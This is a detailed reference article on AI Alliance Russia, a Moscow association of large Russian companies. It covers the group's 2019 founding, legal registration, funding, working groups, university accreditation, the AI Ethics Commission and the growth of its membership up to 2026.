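# AI Alliance Russia: members, governance and leadership

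## How six founders formed a registered association, 2019–2020

AI Alliance Russia (the Alliance) is an association of large Russian companies that develop artificial intelligence or use it in their business. Its Russian name translates as the Association "Alliance in the Field of Artificial Intelligence". Six organisations agreed to form it in November 2019, and by March 2025 it had 17 member companies. On its English home page, the Alliance describes its mission as being "the center of development of artificial intelligence in Russia" and securing technological leadership for the country and its corporate members. Most of its work concerns legislation, university and school education, and the spread of AI through Russian industry. Much of the public information about the Alliance comes from the Alliance itself or from executives of its members, and there are few outside checks.

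Two separate bodies have similar names. IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance in 2023. The United Nations Industrial Development Organization's *AI Alliance Network* lists the Moscow-based network of that name as an informal, voluntary community for exchanging views and expertise. The Russian Alliance publicises the network's research but is itself a legal entity with a charter and a tax number.

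### The agreement at AI Journey

Presidential Decree No. 490 of 10 October 2019, *О развитии искусственного интеллекта в Российской Федерации*, enacted a national AI strategy running to 2030. On 8 November, Sberbank's chief executive, Herman Gref, announced the alliance at Sberbank's AI Journey conference. According to TASS's *Russian majors to create AI alliance, says Sberbank CEO*, Gref named six members: Sberbank, the internet companies Yandex and Mail.ru Group (later renamed VK), the mobile operator MTS, the oil company Gazprom Neft, and the Russian Direct Investment Fund (RDIF), a state fund.

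EWDN, a news site on the Russian technology business, dates the signing to 9 November. A year later, the news agency RIA Novosti described the document as a cooperation agreement for the creation of an alliance, in an item that AI Alliance Russia reposted on its Russian news page. So the six founders had agreed to create an alliance but had not yet settled its legal form.

Gref said the project would be a public-private partnership. The government's partner would be Maxim Akimov, then a deputy prime minister, and the Ministry of Economic Development would be in charge of the subject. Any company could join, "from major to small ones". Under a 2015 Russian statute, a public-private partnership is a contract in which a private firm builds or runs a facility for a public authority and the two share the costs and risks. Gref named no such contract and was probably using the phrase loosely.

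The business daily Vedomosti gave a more exact account, which EWDN summarised. The alliance would not be a legal entity, but it could carry out projects by setting up other vehicles, including public-private partnerships, private companies, investment funds and associations. Akimov would coordinate on the government side, and the founders would soon draw up a plan dividing projects and responsibilities among themselves. They did not intend to ask for money from the state budget and hoped to attract private investors. Gref had presented the public-private partnership as the form of the whole undertaking, whereas Vedomosti described it as one tool the alliance might use for a project.

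### Six founders and their owners

The founders were very different businesses, and the state stood behind three of them.

| Founder | Business in 2019 | Who controlled it in November 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Sberbank | Russia's largest bank | The state, through the Central Bank's majority stake |
| Gazprom Neft | Oil production and refining | Gazprom, in which the state held a majority |
| RDIF | Sovereign investment fund | The state |
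| MTS | Mobile telephone operator | AFK Sistema, the private holding company of Vladimir Yevtushenkov |
| Mail.ru Group | Social networks, games, online commerce | A joint venture in which Alisher Usmanov's companies held the majority, with the state-linked Gazprombank and Rostec as partners |
| Yandex | Internet search and related services | Its founder Arkady Volozh held the largest block of votes; the shares traded on Nasdaq |

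Two of the three private founders also had ties to the state. State-linked shareholders owned part of the venture that controlled Mail.ru Group, and Sberbank still held a "golden share" in Yandex that let the bank veto the sale of a large stake in the company.

Gazprom Neft, the only industrial company among the six, gave the most specific reason for joining. Its chief executive, Alexander Dyukov, expected a "synergetic effect" from bringing together firms from different industries that already had some competence in AI. The company also had its own uses for AI in mind. According to TASS's *Gazprom Neft becomes first industrial company in AI alliance*, an AI system for oil prospecting had already raised output at a field in Yamal, in the Russian Arctic. By 2030, the company wanted to halve the time it takes to get first oil from a field and carry out major projects 40% faster.

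Gref made a broader case for Sberbank, saying that the six had taken the lead in a technology that mattered to the whole country and to every industry. The remaining accounts describe what a founder would contribute rather than why it joined. EWDN reported that Mail.ru Group would help put the technology to practical use, including in services for other businesses. MTS might contribute anonymised data from its 78 million customers. RDIF offered money and contacts. The fund claimed to have attracted at least $2 billion from Russian and foreign sources to Russian AI companies, and bne IntelliNews reported in *Sberbank to create AI alliance, launches supercomputer* (2019) that it would take charge of financing and of selling the resulting products abroad.

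No stated reason for Yandex's joining has been found. It was testing driverless cars at the time, and one of the alliance's declared aims was to help develop rules for driverless transport, so that may have been why it joined.

Kirill Bulatov, the Alliance's first known head, told TASS in November 2020 that the heads of the six companies had come to a shared realisation about a year earlier. Their further development depended, he said, on how quickly legislators passed laws that let new products onto the market and how widely government and business adopted the technology. This motive is more practical than the "leading positions on global markets" that the founders had declared at the signing. The companies wanted friendlier rules and more customers, and acting together gave them more influence over both.

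### Registration

The founders seem to have dropped the idea of an alliance without legal personality within about a year. The best evidence for the date is the association's state registration number, 1207700257643. BlackSeaNews' *AI Alliance Russia (Alliance)*, an entry in a Ukrainian database of organisations under sanctions, lists this number and the association's tax number, 9725034035.

In a Russian registration number of this type, the second and third digits give the year of the entry and the next two give the region, so this one points to 2020 and Moscow. The last digit is a check digit, which should equal the remainder when the first twelve digits are divided by 11. Here both are 3, so a copying error is unlikely, but the number still comes from a secondary source and not from the state register. No source found gives the day of registration or the text of the charter.

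The database includes the Alliance because Canada sanctioned it on 19 February 2026. Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending the Special Economic Measures (Russia) Regulations* (2026) lists it as item 768 under its English name, without a registration number. OpenSanctions' *AI Alliance Russia*, an entry in another database, links that listing to the association's Russian name.

Other signs of registration in 2020 are weak. In a December 2020 release, Bulatov spoke of "the first months" of the Alliance's work, which would be an odd phrase for a body already a year old. The English version of the TASS interview refers to "the Association's budget", but the Russian original has *obyedineniye*, a general word for any grouping, so the phrase does not prove that an association existed by then.

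Firm evidence of the association's legal status dates from after 2020. In AI Alliance Russia's *Политика обработки персональных данных* (2022), a personal data policy dated 25 August 2022, the organisation calls itself an association and lists its charter and the federal law on non-commercial organisations among its legal grounds for processing personal data. A charter was therefore in force by August 2022. AI Alliance Russia's *Политика обработки персональных данных* (2024) repeats both references. By July 2026 the association's registered address was 4 Romanov Lane, building 2, in central Moscow, according to AI Alliance Russia's *The AI Alliance serves as a mechanism for accelerating the adoption* (2026).

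### What an association is in Russian law

Russia's law on non-commercial organisations lists associations and unions among the permitted forms. Articles 123.8 to 123.11 of the Civil Code govern them, along with the code's general provisions on corporations. Article 123.8 defines an association as a union of legal entities, citizens or both, created to represent and protect common interests or to pursue another non-commercial aim. Membership is voluntary unless a statute makes it compulsory. An association has no shares and pays no dividends. It owns its property and is liable for its own debts. Members are not liable for those debts unless a statute or the charter makes them so, and the association is not normally liable for its members' debts.

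Two founders are enough to create one. They must adopt a charter, and article 123.9 prescribes much of its content:

- the aims of the association;
- how members join and leave;
- which bodies it has, what each may decide, and which decisions need unanimity or a qualified majority;
- the members' property rights and duties;
- what happens to the property if the association closes.

The missing charter matters because the code leaves much to it, including most of what an outsider would want to know about the balance of power between, say, Sberbank and a smaller member.

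The highest body is the general meeting of members. Only the meeting can set the association's priorities, change the charter, determine how members are admitted and expelled, or decide on reorganisation and closure. It also decides how members' fees are calculated and paid, and whether members must make extra contributions. By default it also appoints the other bodies and approves the annual accounts, but the charter may give those two powers to another collective body.

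The association must have a single executive under the general meeting, such as a director or president, who runs it from day to day and acts in its name. The charter may add a collective executive, usually a management board, and a supervisory board to oversee the executives. Executives may fill no more than a quarter of the seats on the supervisory board, and none of them may chair it. The Alliance's Supervisory Board approved the appointment of a director in March 2025. If the association follows its own rules, the charter must have moved the power to appoint a director from the general meeting to the board.

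Members must pay the fees the charter provides for and make any extra contribution the general meeting decides on. They must not disclose the association's confidential information or knowingly act to harm the association. They can take part in running it, inspect its accounts, challenge its decisions in court, and use its services on equal terms with other members, normally free of charge. A member may leave at any time but cannot sell or transfer its membership.

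This was a light commitment for six companies that compete in some markets. None had to merge any of its business or risk capital beyond its contributions, and each could leave. Unlike the 2019 agreement, the association could employ staff, sign contracts and hold a budget in its own name.

### The first director and the question of money

When and how Bulatov took office is unclear. TASS called him the head of the alliance on 10 November 2020, and the Alliance called him director in a release on 1 December. The release presents a study of more than 600 degree programmes at 80 Russian universities, which Gazprom Neft led with help from MTS, Yandex, Mail.ru Group and Sberbank. In it, Bulatov also set a goal for the next three years of creating demand for AI products and launching a platform for developing the technology and training experts. The release does not mention registration or a meeting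 of the Alliance's Council, its governing body at the time, and no account of the Council's first meeting has surfaced elsewhere.

Bulatov told TASS that the Alliance's working principles ruled out taking state funds and that its budget consisted of the participating companies' money. This matches what Vedomosti had reported a year earlier, and no source found for this report contradicts it.

Bulatov's statement can rule out subsidies and grants, but not money from firms whose boards the state controls. A state-controlled company's money legally belongs to the company, so a fee from Sberbank or Gazprom Neft is not a payment from the federal budget, even though the state ultimately controls both. RDIF is harder to classify because the state itself supplied the fund's capital. If all six founders had paid equal fees in 2020, half of the budget would have come from organisations under state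 control. The actual fees are unknown, so the real share could be higher or lower.

The statement also covers only the Alliance's own budget. The university study shows that members contributed staff time too. Some members had public duties as well as commercial ones. RIA Novosti noted in the same month that Sberbank was the federal centre of competence for AI, responsible for developing the field in Russia. The Alliance could therefore decline state money and still have a leading member that carried out state policy.

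Canada's government attributes a much larger role to the state. The statement accompanying its 2026 sanctions describes "strong state direction and control" of the institutes, design bureaus and enterprises behind Russian AI. But that passage is about the whole sector, and it gives no evidence about the Alliance's finances and no specific reason for listing the Alliance.

Later information on funding is scarce. The Alliance's English home page, with news up to August 2026, has no fee scale, accounts or charter, and its only statement on the budget is still Bulatov's from 2020. Some figures probably exist in official files. *О некоммерческих организациях* (1996), the Russian federal law on non-commercial organisations, requires them to report their activities, governing bodies and spending to the Ministry of Justice, with lighter duties for some small ones.

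## Working groups, accreditation and the Ethics Commission, 2020–2024

The founders tried to keep their rivalries out of the new association. Bulatov told TASS in November 2020 that it would concentrate on tasks the companies could handle better together and would exclude competition between them. The lines of activity he described then barely changed. In April 2024, AI Alliance Russia listed five on its Russian front page:

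- education, which covers the training of specialists and teachers and the accreditation of university courses;
- regulation, which covers personal data law, approaches to regulating AI, ethics and technical standards;
- communication, meaning the exchange of experience between companies, researchers and other organisations;
- data, including wider access to open data and a marketplace for labelled data;
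- investment, meaning better conditions for private investors, business angels and funds to put money into AI.

The site's news list also describes the 1 December 2020 release as a report on the Council's first meeting since the Alliance's legal registration, so the association existed by then.

The Alliance named leaders for only two of the five lines, both employees of member companies. Andrey Neznamov, who ran Sberbank's AI Regulation Centre, headed the working group on regulation by May 2021. Ilya Dementyev, rector of Gazprom Neft's corporate university, headed the one on higher education by September 2021.

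There are only hints about the other three lines. The board met in late March 2021, and in the release that followed, RDIF's chief executive spoke about investment, the president of MTS about data and Gref about schools. These topics may reflect a division of labour, or the press office may just have divided them among the speakers for the release.

The main investment project announced that month was AI-Hub, a platform where AI developers could find clients and investors and access the members' start-up accelerators. RUSSOFT's *Russia’s AI Alliance launches training programs, contests and an investment platform* (2021) adds that foreigners could take part. No later headline in the Alliance's news list, which runs to April 2024, mentions AI-Hub.

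The Alliance's work on regulation is better documented. In May 2021, Neznamov co-chaired a day of discussion on anonymizing personal data, attended by officials from the presidential administration, two ministries and the communications regulator. In December 2022, the upper house of parliament approved amendments that made it easier to use public-private partnerships for AI projects. The Alliance says it helped draft them, but it is unknown how much of the text came from its members.

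### The expert commission

In November 2020, the Alliance opened a public library of Russian AI projects, AI Russia Works, to show other businesses what the technology could do. Any company could submit a project free of charge. A panel of specialists from all six founders considered how mature the system was, how well its developers had worked out the AI component, and its effect on the business. The Alliance first called the panel an expert council and later an expert commission. By February 2021, 120 companies had applied, and by late March the library held more than 80 cases.

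The commission also helped choose the winners of the AI Russia Awards, first held in 2021. It voted by secret ballot, alongside a jury of senior managers from large companies, in four business categories: higher revenue, lower costs, higher productivity and better quality. An open online vote decided two other prizes, for social impact and for popularising AI.

The founders both judged the competition and entered it. Elina Isagulova, a vice-president of Mail.ru Group, chaired the jury, and the revenue prize went to a system that a Mail.ru Group team had built for the electricity company Rosseti Centre. Gazprom Neft had a finalist in the productivity category. The other three business prizes went to projects by Cognitive Pilot, Tinkoff and Botkin.AI, none of which was a founder. No known rule required judges to step aside when their own company's entry was considered. The founders could give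 their own projects a place in the library, which Bulatov called a mark of quality.

### The objection to rules on recommendation algorithms

By late March 2021, the Association of Lawyers of Russia had sent the digital minister and two senior members of parliament its proposals for regulating recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which posts, films or goods a user sees. Under the proposals, users could switch recommendations off, the authorities would control the use of algorithms to promote illegal content, and independent auditors would check whether the algorithms complied with the law.

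The Alliance objected on 1 April on behalf of all six founders. It called the proposals harsh and argued that social networks, news aggregators, online cinemas and marketplaces used algorithms too differently for a single set of rules. It said such rules could put Russian services at a disadvantage to foreign ones, and that some of the requirements might be technically impossible to meet. It also said an off switch could make personalised services worse for users and hurt businesses that relied on recommendations to promote their goods. The Alliance also wanted lawmakers to consider existing consumer protection and the work already under way on "digital ethics".

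The founders did not have equal stakes in the matter. Recommendations were central to the services of Yandex and Mail.ru Group, while Gazprom Neft, an oil company, had little to fear from an option to switch them off. But the complaint also carried the names of Gazprom Neft, the country's largest bank and a state investment fund, so it reached the government as the position of a much broader group than the internet companies to which it mattered most.

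The members also pursued the self-regulation they had recommended. By September 2022, the Ethics Commission, described below, had a working group on recommendation services. According to AI Alliance Russia's *AI Ethics Code*, an early version of the Commission's site, one of the group's two heads was the vice-president of MTS for government relations, and its members included staff of Yandex, VK, Sberbank, Gazprom Neft and the online retailer Ozon. Parliament still passed a law in July 2023 that requires services to tell users about recommendation algorithms and publish the rules by which they work. It is unclear how far the Alliance influenced the law's content.

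### Accreditation of university programmes

The Alliance's work on universities began with its members' recruitment shortfall, which they calculated at about 4,000 young specialists in AI and data analysis a year. The 2020 study of degree programmes, led by Gazprom Neft, found that teaching varied widely and that universities were not fully ready to respond quickly to employers' needs.

Experts from the Alliance and leading universities then drew up a model of six professions and 36 competencies. For each profession, the model specifies how well a graduate must master each competency. The professions in demand included data analysts, data engineers and AI architects. The companies could use the model as a common standard for comparing university courses with the jobs they wanted to fill.

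In February 2021, the Alliance announced that the Ministry of Science and Higher Education had added it to the list of organisations that carry out "professional-public accreditation". Article 96 of Russia's 2012 law on education gives employers and their associations the right to assess courses and certify that graduates meet professional standards and the needs of the labour market, although the Alliance later described this right as granted by the ministry. The listing mattered because it officially recognised the Alliance as an accrediting body.

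Any Russian university could apply. The Alliance's experts looked at four things:

- whether employers took part in the teaching;
- whether the teachers were qualified;
- whether the university had the necessary technical resources;
- whether graduates' skills matched employers' requirements.

In January 2022, the Higher School of Economics (HSE), ITMO University and Ural Federal University became the first three universities to pass accreditation. It covered bachelor's, master's and further education programmes in data analysis.

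Accreditation gives a university a public endorsement from some of the country's largest employers of AI specialists. Alexander Vedyakhin, first deputy chairman of Sberbank's management board, described it as a tool for both independent assessment and marketing. The state considers this accreditation when reviewing a university, but it does not replace state accreditation, which allows a university to issue state-recognised diplomas. It also does not bring in public money, guarantee graduates a job or make the university a member of the Alliance.

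"Independent" also needs qualification. The assessors did not work for the universities or the state, but they represented companies that wanted to hire the graduates, and they applied a model those companies had helped to write. HSE had an even closer connection, because from October 2021 it ran courses based on the same model for teachers from other universities, more than 200 of whom completed the first module. The three universities may still have deserved to pass, since all were established centres for the subject. But accreditation therefore measured how well a course suited large employers, which is only one test of a good education.

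The Alliance's news list up to April 2024 has no headline about a second round. By then the Alliance had turned to a broader tool, a rating that covered 180 universities in 2023 and, according to AI Alliance Russia, 203 in 2025.

### The Ethics Commission and its voters

The Ethics Commission exists to put Russia's AI Code of Ethics into practice. The Alliance drafted the Code, and the six founders and other organisations signed it on 26 October 2021. The Code is voluntary and non-binding, applies to civilian AI, and covers questions the law does not yet regulate. Its principles include non-discrimination, data security, respect for human autonomy, responsibility for the consequences of using AI, and telling people when they are dealing with a machine.

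The presidential administration and the Ministry of Economic Development supported the drafting of the Code, and TASS's *First code of ethics of artificial intelligence signed in Russia* reported that the Code would become part of the government's federal AI project.

The Code provided for a national commission and for ethics officers at the organisations that signed it. On 30 May 2022, a general meeting of these officers and the signatories, by then more than forty, created the Commission and elected Neznamov as its chair. AI Alliance Russia's *A Commission on AI Ethics has been established in Russia* (2022) describes it as a coordinating body, with the Alliance as its secretariat. The Commission reviews every application to sign the Code and issues recommendations on ethical problems.

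Three working groups were to develop a method for assessing the risks of AI systems, collect good practice and write criteria for judging whether signatories complied with the Code. A fourth dealt with recommendation services. In July 2023, the Alliance announced a group on medicine, which signatories and ethics officers had decided at a meeting to create. Andrey Vorobyov of the medical technology company Newdiamed became its leader, and its members included medical AI developers such as Sberbank's subsidiary SberMedII.

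Neznamov said in 2022 that Russia had developed both the Code and tools to monitor compliance with it. Two years later, he listed the Commission's results: more than 20 signing rounds, published recommendations, two declarations by market leaders that built on the Code, and a White Paper in preparation. The list included no finding that any signatory had kept or broken the Code. The Commission can advise and persuade, but it has no known power to penalise signatories.

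The Ethics Commission's electorate is quite different from the Alliance's membership, because an organisation of almost any kind can sign the AI Code of Ethics and then send a representative to vote on the Commission. Joining the Alliance does not make a company a signatory. T-Bank joined in August 2024 but signed the Code only that October, as AI Alliance Russia's *New participants join AI Code of Ethics at AI Ethics Forum* (2024) records.

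By the July 2024 election, the Code had more than 380 signatories from 21 jurisdictions. Even the 17 companies that belonged to the Alliance by March 2025 would have made up less than 5% of them. Some voters had signed only recently. Financial University signed on 31 May 2024, according to AI Alliance Russia's *New entrants join the AI Code of Ethics at the Gravity* (2024), and eight weeks later one of its department heads, Mikhail Koroteev, won a seat.

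The Alliance announced the result on 26 July. Neznamov remained chair, and the Commission grew from ten people to at least sixteen. The table compares the two elected line-ups. The second comes from AI Alliance Russia's *The new composition of the Commission* (2024), whose English text has one further entry that is garbled and probably repeats Sergey Izrailit's name.

| Background | Elected in May 2022 | Elected in July 2024 |
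|---|---|---|
| Founders of the Alliance | Neznamov (Sberbank, chair), Alexander Krainov (Yandex), Elena Suragina (MTS) | Neznamov (Sberbank, chair), Krainov (Yandex) |
| Universities | Anna Abramova (MGIMO), Daria Chirva (ITMO), Vladimir Nelyub (Bauman), Alexander Tormasov (Innopolis), Yuri Tsvetkov (Skoltech) | Abramova (MGIMO), Vladislav Arkhipov (St Petersburg State), Chirva (ITMO), Ksenia Ekimova (Plekhanov), Koroteev (Financial University), Andrey Kuleshov (MIPT), Anastasia Ugleva (HSE) |
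| Other organisations | Izrailit (Skolkovo Foundation), Alexander Malakhov (Center for Strategic Research) | Elena Avakyan (Federal Chamber of Lawyers), Alexey Byrdin (Internet Video), Izrailit (Skolkovo Foundation), Mikhail Natenzon (PhthisisBioMed), Ilya Pomerantsev (Globus), Roman Reshetnikov (Moscow's telemedicine centre), Vorobyov (Newdiamed) |

Suragina became an observer, as did Sergey Astakhov of the government's Analytical Center. The Alliance published no vote counts, turnout figures or list of losing candidates, so it is impossible to tell whether Neznamov faced an opponent.

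The founders' share of seats fell from three in ten to about one in eight, but Sberbank's influence did not shrink in proportion. It supplied both the chair and the executive secretary, Sofia Fokina, whom AI Alliance Russia's *AI Ethics Advisory Council* lists as a Sberbank employee. Neznamov compiled the Commission's main publication, AI Alliance Russia's *The White Paper on Ethics in AI* (2024), and Krainov of Yandex was its scientific editor. It discusses 42 ethical questions. The Commission also has some control over who elects it, because it approves new signatories. In September 2023 it accepted 39 applications, which brought the total to 226.

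The number of potential voters has since more than tripled. DataGuidance's *Russia* (2024) reported that 423 organisations had signed in connection with a technology congress that September. These were probably all new signatories, because the total had already passed 400 and was above 900 by 2025, according to Global Digital Forum's *From Principles to Practice*. AI Alliance Russia (2025) lists foreign signatories including institutes of the Belarusian academy of sciences, a Serbian AI association and an association of electric vehicle drivers.

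By April 2026, the Code had 1,294 signatories, according to AI Alliance Russia's *AI Ethics Code*, the current version of the Commission's site. Neznamov was still chair. The site also listed seven members who were not among those named in July 2024, including Lyudmila Bokova of MTS and Stanislav Kulbyatsky, the Alliance's first deputy director. How they obtained their seats is unclear. The first two elections were about two years apart, so a third would have been due in mid-2026, but the Alliance's English news page, which has items up to August 2026, reports no such vote.

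## How membership grew from six companies, 2022–2026

For three years after the agreement of November 2019, the six founders were the Alliance's only known members. On 24 November 2022, five more companies signed a memorandum of accession: the petrochemicals producer Sibur, the fertiliser maker Uralchem, the agricultural group Rusagro, the steelmaker Severstal and the housing developer Samolet. They greatly broadened the Alliance's base in industry, farming and construction. All five were still members in February 2024, when Skoltech, a research university in Moscow, listed the Alliance's main companies (Skoltech, 2024).

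The next member known to join was T-Bank, formerly Tinkoff, on 20 August 2024. In its announcement, T-Bank (2024) named the same ten existing members as Skoltech had. Both lists ended with a phrase such as "and others", so neither is complete.

### Seventeen members, twelve names

The only membership total on record dates from March 2025. In AI Alliance Russia's *Valeria Vorobyova appointed Director of the AI Alliance* (2025), Vedyakhin, who chairs the Supervisory Board and holds a post at Sberbank, put the membership at 17 companies without naming them. The six founders, the five companies that joined in 2022 and T-Bank make 12, so at least five more must have joined by March 2025, and more than five if any had left.

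The best source of further names is AI Alliance Russia's *Alfa-Bank Hosted an AI Alliance Meetup on Assessing the Financial Impact* (2026), which lists 15 companies that attended as members. The meetup, held at Alfa-Bank's office on 16 June 2026, brought together more than 80 people to discuss how to measure the financial effect of AI. Sberbank, Gazprom Neft, VK, Uralchem and T-Bank were already known to be members, but the other ten companies do not appear as members in any earlier source found.

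One of the ten, Aeroflot, cannot have been among the 17. According to TASS's *Aeroflot to join alliance of companies in AI industry in 2025* (2025), Aeroflot's deputy head for information technology said in June 2025 that the airline planned to join formally in the third quarter. It was already working with the Alliance in a joint group on AI in transport and logistics.

The table covers every company known to have joined after 2019.

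| Company | Sector | Joined | Evidence of membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sibur | Petrochemicals | 24 November 2022 | Skoltech, February 2024; T-Bank, August 2024 |
| Uralchem | Fertilisers | 24 November 2022 | Skoltech, February 2024; AI Alliance Russia, June 2026 |
| Rusagro | Farming and food | 24 November 2022 | Skoltech, February 2024; T-Bank, August 2024 |
| Severstal | Steel | 24 November 2022 | Skoltech, February 2024; T-Bank, August 2024 |
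| Samolet | Housing development | 24 November 2022 | Skoltech, February 2024; T-Bank, August 2024 |
| T-Bank | Banking | 20 August 2024 | T-Bank, August 2024; AI Alliance Russia, June 2026 |
| Aeroflot | Air travel | Between June 2025 and June 2026 | TASS, June 2025 (plan to join); AI Alliance Russia, June 2026 |
| Alfa-Bank | Banking | By June 2026 | AI Alliance Russia, June 2026 |
| Avito | Online classified advertising | By June 2026 | AI Alliance Russia, June 2026 |
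| Beeline (VimpelCom) | Telecommunications | By June 2026 | AI Alliance Russia, June 2026 |
| DOM.RF | Housing finance | By June 2026 | AI Alliance Russia, June 2026 |
| Kaspersky Lab | Cybersecurity | By June 2026 | AI Alliance Russia, June 2026 |
| Moscow Exchange | Securities trading | By June 2026 | AI Alliance Russia, June 2026 |
| Norilsk Nickel | Mining and metals | By June 2026 | AI Alliance Russia, June 2026 |
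| PhosAgro | Fertilisers | By June 2026 | AI Alliance Russia, June 2026 |
| Rostelecom | Telecommunications | By June 2026 | AI Alliance Russia, June 2026 |

Excluding Aeroflot, nine candidates could fill the five places unaccounted for in March 2025. If none of the first twelve members had left by then, five of the nine had already joined and the other four joined later. If all nine had already joined, four of the first twelve must have left. Both calculations assume that the Alliance had no other members that missed the meetup, which may be wrong.

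No membership total for 2026 has been found. AI Alliance Russia's English home page shows members only as logos, followed by the Russian for "and others". At least 16 companies belonged to the Alliance in mid-2026, including Yandex. Yandex was not on the attendance list, but Vedyakhin called it a member a month later in AI Alliance Russia's *Members of the AI Alliance are laying* (2026).

No source was found that names these six earlier members as members in 2026: MTS, RDIF, Sibur, Rusagro, Severstal and Samolet. If all of them had stayed, the Alliance would have had at least 22 members. No announcement of a departure was found either, and the case of Yandex is a good reason not to treat absence from one meeting as a sign of leaving. The home page still carries comments by managers from Sibur, Rusagro, Severstal and Samolet under the heading "Alliance leaders", but these are weak evidence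 of membership in 2026 because the same comments were already on the Russian site in April 2024.

With the newcomers, the Alliance had at least five financial companies: Sberbank, T-Bank, Alfa-Bank, Moscow Exchange and DOM.RF. The state controls three of the ten companies that first appeared in 2026, namely Aeroflot, DOM.RF and Rostelecom.

### MTS and its subsidiary

MTS is the only founder whose membership was in doubt by 2024. Skoltech and T-Bank each named ten of the eleven companies known to have joined by the end of 2022, omitting only MTS.

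Its AI subsidiary, MTS AI, was more visible. Its executive director, Dmitry Markov, was among the "Alliance leaders" who commented on Russia's revised AI strategy. Then, on 13 March 2024, Alliance members signed a declaration on the responsible development and use of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The declaration sets out ethical principles and recommendations for developers, researchers and users. Sberbank, Yandex and MTS AI signed it as member companies, while universities and research institutes signed as a separate group.

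MTS AI also announced that Valentin Malykh, its head of natural language processing research, had joined the Alliance's Science Council. His appointment is weak evidence of the company's membership, since the council chose scientists for their own records and included three from Skoltech, which is not a known member.

So the MTS group probably still belonged to the Alliance in March 2024, with MTS AI representing it publicly. It is less clear whether MTS or MTS AI was the member. Membership is not transferable, so MTS AI would have had to join in its own right, and there is no known record that it did. MTS may have remained the member and let MTS AI speak for the group.

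No later source found lists either company as a member. MTS has kept ties to the Alliance that don't require membership. The Alliance lists the parent company among the signatories of the AI Code of Ethics, and MTS sent representatives to the first meeting of the Alliance's telecommunications club in April 2026.

### Rostelecom

Only one source, the attendance list of June 2026, shows that Rostelecom is a member. Two months earlier, the company became chair of the new telecommunications club, according to AI Alliance Russia's *AI Alliance and ICT Companies Join Forces to Accelerate AI Adoption* (2026). The Alliance did not describe Rostelecom as a member then, and clubs are open to non-members. The mobile operators MegaFon and T2 also attended the club's first meeting, and neither is on any membership list found.

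Rostelecom had therefore joined by 16 June 2026, and possibly much earlier. It may have been one of the unnamed companies counted in the March 2025 total. It probably joined before it took the chair, since the Alliance would have had good reason to give such a prominent role to a member, but this is a guess. There is no known memorandum or announcement of its joining, though there are for the 2022 entrants and T-Bank.

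### What the entrants wanted

T-Bank gave the fullest account of why a company would join. Its chief executive, Stanislav Bliznyuk, said membership would make it easier to share knowledge and experience with the market's leading companies. The heads of the member companies met on the day T-Bank joined to discuss what they could do together, and the bank listed several plans in its announcement.

Some of these would mainly help T-Bank. It ran a competition for schoolteachers with a prize grant of 150,000 roubles, which the Alliance would help expand and publicise. T-Bank would also join the Alliance's work on education, which included an AI course for business owners and senior managers that the Alliance was preparing with HSE. The bank also hoped companies would exchange more of the AI tools they had developed.

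In return, T-Bank offered expertise in two areas, the first of which was school competitions. Central University, which T-Bank says it created with support from major Russian companies, had helped train the Russian team that came first at the 2024 International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence. The Alliance would help prepare future teams.

The second was MERA, the Alliance's open benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing large language models in Russian. Sberbank had proposed it to the Alliance in November 2023. The Alliance reported that the first round covered more than 20 models and 21 tasks, with human scores for comparison. T-Bank said it was ready to help at every stage, from building the datasets to analysing the results.

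T-Bank also had a commercial interest in MERA that it did not mention. A month before joining, it had released its own language model, T-Lite, for anyone to use. A company that helps choose a benchmark's tasks can influence which abilities count, and a good score is useful advertising. Its competitors Sberbank and Yandex also develop language models, so T-Bank had a reason to want a say in the test alongside them.

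The olympiad plan went ahead, and in May 2026 the Alliance reported holding a training camp with Central University for 60 pupils from 23 Russian cities. That August, the national team won seven gold medals and one bronze and came first for the third year running. The Alliance can take only part of the credit, because the team had already won in 2024, before T-Bank joined. It is unclear whether the teachers' competition grew as planned or how much T-Bank contributed to MERA.

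Vedyakhin welcomed T-Bank to a "club of leaders" that create AI technologies and are the first to use them in their industries. This sounds more selective than Gref's promise in 2019 that companies of any size could join, or the claim on the English home page that the Alliance "is open to all". The rules may allow small firms to join, but every member named so far is a large company or a state investment fund.

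The five companies that joined in 2022 left no comparable explanation. Their managers' later comments on the national AI strategy give some idea of their interests:

- Svetlana Potapova of Severstal was concerned about the shortage of AI specialists and wanted companies to give universities real problems for students to work on.
- Alexey Vinnichenko of Sibur hoped the strategy would remove barriers to developing and using Russian AI.
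- Ekaterina Linkevich of Samolet wanted business and the state to build a strong technical and scientific base.
- Artem Petrov of Rusagro stressed the importance of state support for AI in agriculture.
- Tatyana Surdina of Uralchem expected the strategy to help agriculture, where her company was developing a digital assistant for agronomists.

In July 2023, less than eight months after Rusagro and Uralchem joined, the Alliance created its first industry club, for agriculture, an interest the two companies shared.

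Alfa-Bank seems to have wanted to shape common practice in its field. At the June 2026 meetup, Mikhail Vasilyev, who oversees the bank's AI systems, said that membership let the bank build its expertise and contribute to methods for the whole industry. One of his examples was managing model risk, the danger that a faulty or misused model will lead to bad decisions and losses. In November 2026, Alfa-Bank and AI Alliance Russia announced a working group on managing this risk.

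### Universities, clubs and signatories

There is no known evidence that any university has joined the association. The law would not prevent it, but the March 2024 declaration and the June 2026 attendance list both separated universities from member companies. The attendance list put Central University among "other invited companies and partners", although it works more closely with the Alliance than most universities do.

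Some of the confusion comes from the Russian word *uchastniki*, which can mean members or participants. The Alliance uses it as the heading above its members' logos, but also used it for the roughly 30 medical centres, research institutes and developers that joined its healthcare club in February 2024.

Universities have several other roles:

- They sign the Code of Ethics. AI Alliance Russia's *New entrants join the AI Code of Ethics* (2024) includes the Presidential Academy, known as RANEPA, and Moscow State Linguistic University among that May's signatories.
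- They apply to have their courses accredited, and the Alliance ranks them by the quality of their AI teaching.
- They work with companies through a platform that the Alliance set up in June 2023, partly to address the shortage of AI staff.
- Their researchers sit on the Science Council as individuals. One of the first, Alexander Gasnikov, was rector of Innopolis University at the time, but his seat did not make the university a member.

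In March 2025, Vedyakhin counted more than 100 organisations in the industry clubs and more than 850 signatories of the Code, besides the 17 member companies. Adding these figures to get a total of about 970 would count some organisations more than once. T-Bank, for example, was both a member and a signatory by then. By 2026, Rostelecom would have counted three times, as a member, a signatory and the chair of a club.

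Joining a club or signing the Code does not make an organisation a member, so only the figure of 17 measures the association's size.

The separate AI Alliance Network also had 17 members in late 2025, so the two counts are easy to confuse. In Khaleej Times' *Russia contributes to building the global AI architecture* (2025), Vedyakhin described the network as 17 industry associations from 14 countries with more than 7,000 partners. The network includes universities, which may be another reason people believe that universities belong to the Russian Alliance.

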